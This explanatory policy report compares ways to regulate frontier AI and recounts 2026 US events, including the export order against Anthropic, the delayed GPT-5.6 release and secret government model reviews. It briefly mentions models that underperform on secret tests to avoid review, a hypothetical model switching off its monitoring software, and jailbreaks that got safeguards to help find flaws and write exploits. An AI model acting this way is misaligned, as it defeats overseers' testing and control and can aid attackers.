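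Wills also warns that companies may not know what supervisors expect, that supervisors may block useful innovations and that hackers may target the secrets supervisors hold. Supervisors' remit could spread to matters that other regulators handle better. Companies may also win supervisors over, and the essay on continuous supervision treats this as the one major problem of regulation that supervision tends to make worse. Supervisors might hope for a much better-paid job at the company or come to see things as its staff do. Because they choose what to investigate and whom to punish, a sympathetic supervisor can do the company a lot of favours without breaking a rule.

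For this reason, Wills would use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. A critic could accept the conditions but dispute that frontier AI meets the first, since governments have barely tried the alternatives. Written reasons and quick appeals would make formal orders more accountable but would do little about informal pressure.

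Cost is less of an obstacle, because so few companies are involved. According to the essay, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. At the same ratio, six AI developers would require 90 to 120 supervisors. A government could easily afford that many, though finding enough people with the right skills would be difficult.

### Licensing

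Under a licensing system, the developer has to persuade the government before acting. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for considering such a system. Its 24 contributors, who did not all endorse every claim, included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) describes three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, it is difficult to stop people misusing a model once it is widely available, and models spread quickly. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, people posted the weights on several websites within a week. A regulator that can only punish companies afterwards may therefore act too late. Licensing lets it check a model before release, as drug regulators check medicines before they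 are sold.

To obtain a licence to release a model, a developer would have to meet safety standards, including a thorough risk assessment and scrutiny by outside experts. Anderljung and colleagues sketched how the result might determine the terms of release:

- If the assessment finds no severe risk, frontier regulation adds no restrictions.
- If it finds none but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer monitors the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
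- If it finds severe risks but also safe uses, the developer adds strong safeguards, such as checks on who its customers are.
- If it finds severe risks that safeguards can't reliably control, the developer doesn't release the model and considers deleting it.

The paper suggests that a licence to train might be needed as well, because a model can be stolen before its release and companies use models internally. The government could require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. It notes that Americans already need a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and that most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

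A government that licenses training has to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, so it can judge the company's security and procedures but not the model. In practice, licensing would be close to the regulation of whole companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, although their proposal does not depend on licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They said governments would first need safety standards, good tests and expert staff. Without these, rules could become outdated, burden safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

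The first condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2023, now that AISI has watched two models take over its hardest simulated network, but the preparations have not kept up. The lack of agreed tests for several dangerous abilities is a particular problem for licensing, because the developer has to show that its model is safe. Without those tests, an agency could refuse almost everything or accept weak evidence, and either way it would not be distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones.

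*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models in the United States would almost certainly require legislation, though existing powers might achieve parts of it. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's voluntary review of models in 2026 already amounts to licensing in practice.

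### Orders to halt or withdraw

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require a licence for each model. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

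The secretary would have to move quickly. A provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement, lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. If the secretary doesn't issue one by day 45, the suspension ends, and the secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

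At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the secretary also appoints the hearing officer, and courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of business without a judge reviewing the evidence. That is a serious power to give one official, though judicial review before any suspension might take too long in an emergency.

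The bill is weaker on insight. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill contains no subpoena power or funding and does not require the secretary to act. The organisations that assess the very largest developers must refer an imminent danger within 72 hours, but nobody has to do this for other developers. The secretary could stop any frontier model in the country but might not learn in time that one is dangerous.

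The Hugging Face break-in increased interest in such powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on House legislation that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

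The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for an agency that can block or withdraw models, citing the American aviation regulator as an example. Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

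Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. It might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency. It might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk, so that it could step in only if the required assessments were missing or inadequate, or if the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But an agency whose own tests revealed a danger would have to wait for someone else to confirm it, so much would depend on the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

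### Altman's changing position

In May 2023, two months after he told Swisher that insight should come first, Altman told the US Senate that he supported independent licensing requirements for certain AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*.

His main reason in 2025 was competition. He said American companies needed room to move quickly, or customers would choose a better product from a company without the same restrictions. He thought the United States was ahead of China, but not by much. He still thought some regulation was good, but said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of it going too far.

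In June 2026, Sam Altman returned to Washington and asked Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject compulsory approvals. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* attributes this account to people familiar with his message. He also wanted the government to hire more specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. OpenAI's blueprint from the same week takes the same position.

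Each of these positions could reflect self-interest. The 2023 proposal might have kept out new competitors, because a licence is easier to get for a company that already has lawyers and a safety team. By 2025 OpenAI had a large business that approvals could slow down. The 2026 blueprint could let OpenAI keep control of its releases while audits and tests act, as Khan points out, as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Khan also worries that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it measures, which would give them influence over what counts as dangerous.

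But the same motive could explain either position, so it can't show which one is right. The competition argument has some force, though how much depends on how long approval takes and who needs it. A two-week review would harm a company far less than a six-month one. If foreign models also needed a licence before sale in the United States, American companies would not be at a disadvantage at home, though they still might be abroad. None of this explains why licensing seemed acceptable in 2023. Tech Brew links the change since then to a new administration that opposed regulation and to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

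### One model under four regimes

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. On 5 March, the developer's own tests show that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help.

**Reporting only.** Under the state laws, this discovery is probably not a critical safety incident, because the model hasn't hurt anyone or deceived its developer. The company may mention it in its next quarterly summary to the state, if it has assessed the risks of using the model internally. Otherwise, officials may first read about it in the transparency report on 1 April, when attackers can also start using the model. If the company has promised extra safeguards for a model like this in its framework and doesn't add them, the attorney general can sue. If it has promised none, it can release the model as planned.

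**Testing without a veto.** The company sends the model to CAISI on 5 March, and CAISI has 30 days to test it. Within two weeks, its testers get round the safeguards by rewording their requests. The government warns hospitals and power companies, which start fixing their systems. CAISI recommends stronger safeguards, but the company adopts only the cheap ones, publishes its reasons and releases the model on 5 April. If CAISI has too many other models to test, the company can still release this one on 5 April, without any outside test or warning.

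**Supervision.** The company's supervisor sees the result within days, reads the test logs and talks to the engineers. The supervisor orders a delay, gets the company to let network defenders use the model first, and asks which employees can run it without safeguards. The company fixes the weaknesses, and general release follows in May. A supervisor who trusted the company too much might have accepted its assurances and allowed release on 1 April, while a stricter one might have kept the model back until autumn without explaining what standard it had to meet.

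**Licensing.** The company must show that its safeguards work before it can release the model. On the scale that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, the model has severe risks but also safe uses, so the agency might grant a licence on condition that the company checks its customers' identities. If the agency takes four months to decide, the model comes out in July. Until then, criminals can't buy access, but defenders can't use the model to find weaknesses in their own networks either. A thief could also copy the model from the company's servers during those four months. A release licence doesn't address that risk, though a licence to train could have required better security before the model existed.

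## Voluntary model review in the United States in 2026, and whether it became licensing

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invited developers to show new models to the government. By the end of the month, his administration had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models and had asked OpenAI to hold back another. Critics called this a licensing system, which the White House denied. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

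### Executive Order 14409

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump signed it on 2 June, and the text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review that works like this:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
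2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
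5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If the partners receive the model two weeks before the public, the public could get it 44 days after the government does.

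Every step of the review depends on the developer's consent, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The review also covers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

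Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing rule, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating section 3(c).

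Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Accounts of that draft conflict. The Next Web described a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate models. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the draft with the signed order and found that the draft's review was voluntary and lasted up to 90 days, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. The only other notable change it found was a consulting role for the commerce secretary. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also called the two versions nearly identical. BGR's account is more detailed, and if it is right, the review was already voluntary in the draft and Trump shortened it. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry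 still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. It announced this the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

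Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company worked out that the government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, but outsiders could not compare its account with the government's because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

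The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to American firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. It applied even to those inside the United States because export law can treat showing technology to a foreign national there as an export.

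For 18 days, an American developer needed a government licence to export its models, but not to release them. The requirement came three days after the models had gone on sale, so it was closer to an order to withdraw a product than to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. He wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick acted after Anthropic made several commitments, including to detect and address security risks proactively.

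*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's side of the settlement. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. For future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work. Even so, the government came out of the dispute with more insight, which it gained by using a power to restrict a model.

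Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and others to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this early access did not prevent the order. The two sides had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak had to be before anyone should act. According to *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, a person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. In the terms that Hood and colleagues used, the government had information and a means of changing the company's behaviour, but no settled standard for deciding when the information justified acting.

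Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily somebody else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A government would probably want its own specialists to do the scoring, since a developer whose product might be suspended has a reason to score in its own favor.

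### The GPT-5.6 release

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to the public. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it did so at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It added that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend networks. Altman posted that the limited launch was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone.

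These facts are on the record, but the account of how the request came about depends largely on an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and reportedly wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. The source denied that the administration had become more heavy-handed and said it was responding to a model with abilities like those of Mythos. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

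OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies. The difference is small but important, because officials were deciding who could use the model only if they could remove a company from the list. Otherwise they had insight, and OpenAI made the decision.

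GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, after 13 days. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after further tests by CAISI, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

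The claim of a green light came from OpenAI as well as from an unnamed source, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Altman also said on television that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not specify the changes. They could have been important safeguards, or adjustments to the launch plan that OpenAI would have made anyway.

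The following week CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which companies could have early access to frontier models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story, also includes a White House official's response that the government does not approve releases by private companies. Both statements could be true, because the government could choose a model's early users without approving its general release.

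### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. The executive order had made the benchmark and the threshold classified, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day three unnamed sources said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

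*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that companies invited to a briefing could see the White House framework but not scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left out developers of open-source models, which anyone can download. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

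There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons don't obviously apply to the rules on who reviews a model, how long the review lasts or how a company can object. A start-up that hasn't seen these rules can't tell whether it should volunteer, and if officials later ask it to wait, it can't check whether they treated its competitors the same way. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public also didn't know whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's own testing depends on such sharing.

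The public learns little about the results either. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implemented the order.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then went through the process. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical", so if any model justified a government request for delay or changes, this one did. Altman called the review productive and did not mention any such request. That could mean officials were satisfied, that they asked privately, or that OpenAI had learned from GPT-5.6 what officials would want and done it in advance.

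### The argument that this was licensing

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, had already drawn that conclusion on 29 June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). He had wondered whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry, and concluded from the request to OpenAI that the policy was industry-wide.

Conner made the argument at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the administration now sets the standards that powerful models must meet, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can have them, which he argues is what a licensing agency does. In his view, companies cooperate because of the export controls on Anthropic. The administration never had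 to threaten OpenAI, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

Conner objects mainly to the lack of limits on this power. Congress never granted it, and the administration uses it in near-total secrecy. He writes that under unpublished rules, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. They could also delay a company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical. Still, he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

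The administration replies that the tests and meetings are voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models. Altman partly supports this. He called the GPT-5.6 talks "a very productive process" and said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. This weakens Conner's account of OpenAI's motives, because fear of being treated like Anthropic can't explain why the cooperation began. It might still explain why OpenAI agreed to a delay it disliked.

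Companies and officials both have a stake in how the reviews are described. A company that expects to bring its next model to the same officials has a reason to praise them. Officials have a reason to deny approving anything, because they would share the blame if a model they approved caused a disaster. Anthropic, which had the worst experience, wants a law rather than a purely voluntary system. The law would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic argues that the June order met none of those conditions, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would in effect stop all new frontier releases.

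The comparison with licensing fits OpenAI's experience in June and July, when the company had a finished model it wanted to sell and waited until officials were satisfied. But under the order, unlike formal licensing, a developer can decline to take part, and can release its model if the government does not respond. A licensing system would also normally have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, so companies in the 2026 process had less protection than licence applicants if officials treated them badly.

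### What gives a request its force

Export controls are the strongest source of pressure. They take effect quickly, the government can impose them by private letter, and they threaten any developer with foreign customers or staff, which includes all the leading ones. A company can challenge such an order, but its model may be off the market in the meantime. The controls are also crude because they restrict who may use a model, so officials who want a better safeguard have to cut off users and then negotiate.

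Contracts are another source of pressure, because the federal government is a major customer for many developers. For this reason, Fenwick doubts that "voluntary" fully describes the reviews. The Defense Department has been fighting in court since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over the terms for using its models on classified systems. Just Security noted speculation that the export order was part of the same dispute. No public evidence settles this, and the Amazon report offers another explanation. Whatever the motive, a developer could conclude that being on bad terms with the government is risky.

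Companies also have a reason to join the framework because those outside it don't know the rules. Semafor reported that a company that officials had not briefed would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. In a Fortune newsletter on smaller developers' complaints, Nolan (2026) relayed critics' warning that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start.

It is hard to estimate what a developer would lose by refusing a review, because the number of days lost is an incomplete measure. OpenAI lost 13 days by agreeing to wait, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for about 18. If a developer believes that refusing carries a 50% chance of an order like the one Anthropic received, its expected loss is nine days, so on this measure it should refuse. But a developer can plan for a delay before launch, whereas a sudden withdrawal breaks products that customers have already built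 on the model. Anthropic also could not have known that the order would last only about 18 days. And if every other leading developer has agreed to a review, the one that refuses will attract suspicion from officials, customers and the press, even if its model is safe. The pressure to agree therefore grows as more companies join, even if no official makes a threat.

Developers may also cooperate because they find it useful. Government specialists can find flaws that a company's own staff missed, and if a model later causes harm, its developer would rather have shown it to the authorities first. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much each reason mattered.

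### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

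The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. Companies face no penalty for missing them. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gave 31 January as the deadline for the minimum standards.

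Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, while in the model reviews it shows a model to government specialists. Like the assessors already inside some companies, an auditor may look at how the company works as well as at its models, but the government's insight improves only if officials can read the findings. Because each company picks its auditor, the January standards may matter more than the December deadline. If the standards are vague, a company could meet them without changing anything.

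### The cryptography request

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret (summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, on the news site Digg, December 2026). Only a small team coordinating with the agency would continue the work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had helped to find, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

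The companies replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. They may have agreed to more in private.

This request went further than the one about GPT-5.6. It concerned what the companies could study, long before there was any product to release, and Executive Order 14409 does not provide for such a request. It also shows a drawback of voluntary insight. The companies reported what they had found, and officials reportedly responded by asking them to stop the research. If developers come to expect that response, some may report later or say less. The NSA's concern is understandable, though, because an attack on widely used cryptography could expose banks, hospitals and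 the government's own communications before anyone could replace the cryptography.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. On that view, a pause at two American developers would delay repairs and leave the weaknesses for others to find.

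### Insight or oversight?

The four questions used earlier to classify regimes give different answers for different parts of the same year:

| | Is disclosure compulsory? | What does the government see? | Who decides on release or use? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, as written | No | Models with strong cyber abilities, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | The developer | Nothing under the order |
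| Order to Anthropic, June | No, because it restricted access to the models | The models' safeguards before launch, and later Amazon's report | The Commerce Department for foreign users, and in effect for everyone | Penalties under export law |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | No | The model before general release | OpenAI in law, though it waited for officials | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | The model before release | OpenAI | Unknown |
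| September accord | No | Whatever companies and auditors pass on | The developer | No penalty |
| Cryptography request, December | No | Weaknesses that the companies chose to report | The companies, which announced no pause | Unknown |

Only the order to Anthropic was clearly oversight, because the company had a legal duty to obey it. Executive Order 14409 and the accord provide only insight, and only weakly, since a developer can withhold the information. The GPT-5.6 case falls between insight and oversight. OpenAI kept the legal right to release the model but waited until officials were satisfied, so the government had some of the effect of oversight without the authority.

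For three of the six rows, nobody outside the government and the companies knows what would happen after a refusal. No developer is publicly known to have rejected a request to hold back a model and then released it. The cryptography request may provide the first real evidence if the companies continue the research and the NSA has to decide whether to do more than ask.

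## What happens to the information inside government

A developer's report is of little use to a government until somebody understands it and tells a person who can act on it. The cryptography findings of 2026 reached such people. Jim VandeHei of Axios traced the dispute to private conversations that began in the summer and, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, which interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

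The news had reached people at the NSA who could judge it, since the agency's main work is making and breaking codes. It was also harder to dismiss as one company's boast because three companies had reported it. The administration asked for a pause, and the NSA issued a public warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

By then the secret had been kept for months. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and secrecy made it harder for thieves to know what to look for. But a bank that could have started replacing its encryption in August had no new reason to hurry until December.

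### Where reports get stuck

New York opened an online portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the RAISE Act takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law creates two reporting channels, one of them for critical safety incidents. Suppose a company's routine summary in March mentions that a model sometimes switches off its monitoring software, and an incident report in June describes harm the same model caused. If nobody connects the two, the June report will surprise officials.

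Reading a developer's report well takes practice as well as time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI specialists trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to their own algorithm. People who do this work can often tell from a developer's report whether its testers gave up too early, while a generalist may simply be reassured by the number of refusals. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the federal government failed to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for energy because it lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity. It adds that a small team of analysts could have predicted many of these trends.

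Even experts can misjudge a report they read in isolation. If officials had tested other companies' models with the requests in Amazon's report before acting against Anthropic in June, they would have known how much of the danger was specific to Fable.

CAISI was the obvious office to make that comparison, and it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle between White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, and nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence on the British government. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime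 minister's AI adviser.

### Staff and budgets

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times that amount, so both accounts imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million for the British AISI. AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff and reports having over 100 technical employees.

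CAISI has lacked steady leadership too. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

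These staff numbers allow a rough estimate of how many models each institute could test. If a thorough study of one model takes ten specialists one month, and staff spend half their time building new tests, AISI's 100 technical employees could study 60 models a year. CAISI, with a third as many, could study about 20. Five developers that each produced one new version a month would take up all of AISI's capacity and need three times CAISI's, not counting the Chinese models CAISI also tests. The figure of ten specialists is a guess, but the ratio between the institutes' capacities doesn't depend on it.

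IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that even a limited version of CAISI needs $26 million a year. Representative Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop (2026) reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide $20 million, which is the most a spending ceiling allows but $6 million less than IFP's minimum. The bill would also write CAISI's duties into law, which may matter more than the money, because hiring more staff would not by itself oblige anyone to read CAISI's work.

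### Who should hold the information

American law and practice already spread information about AI across several kinds of institution, each with different habits.

| Holder | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | CAISI, within NIST | Skill in measurement and a tradition of publishing | Little money and no authority |
| Intelligence agency | NSA | Cyber expertise and secure facilities | Outsiders can't check its conclusions |
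| State emergency office | California's Office of Emergency Services | Practice in coordinating a response | No power to demand more detail |
| Financial regulator | New York's Department of Financial Services | Experience with companies' confidential files | Its staff know banks better than models |
| Legislature | Congress | Can change the law and question officials in public | Few technical staff, and many people who might leak |

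The case for a standards body rests largely on trust. In a letter about CAISI's funding (hosted by ARI, 2026), House members called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" with more than a century of experience. Companies may speak more freely to a body that measures things than to one that can punish them. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote economic growth, and a finding that delays an American product works against that goal. Some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security resources, or to the State or Defense departments.

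The office that reads a developer's report can leave the response to another office. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a Treasury office that already sends threat information to financial companies and coordinates responses to incidents. If CAISI found that a new model could break into payment systems, it could warn that office. A state's emergency office could play the same role for the state's hospitals and power companies.

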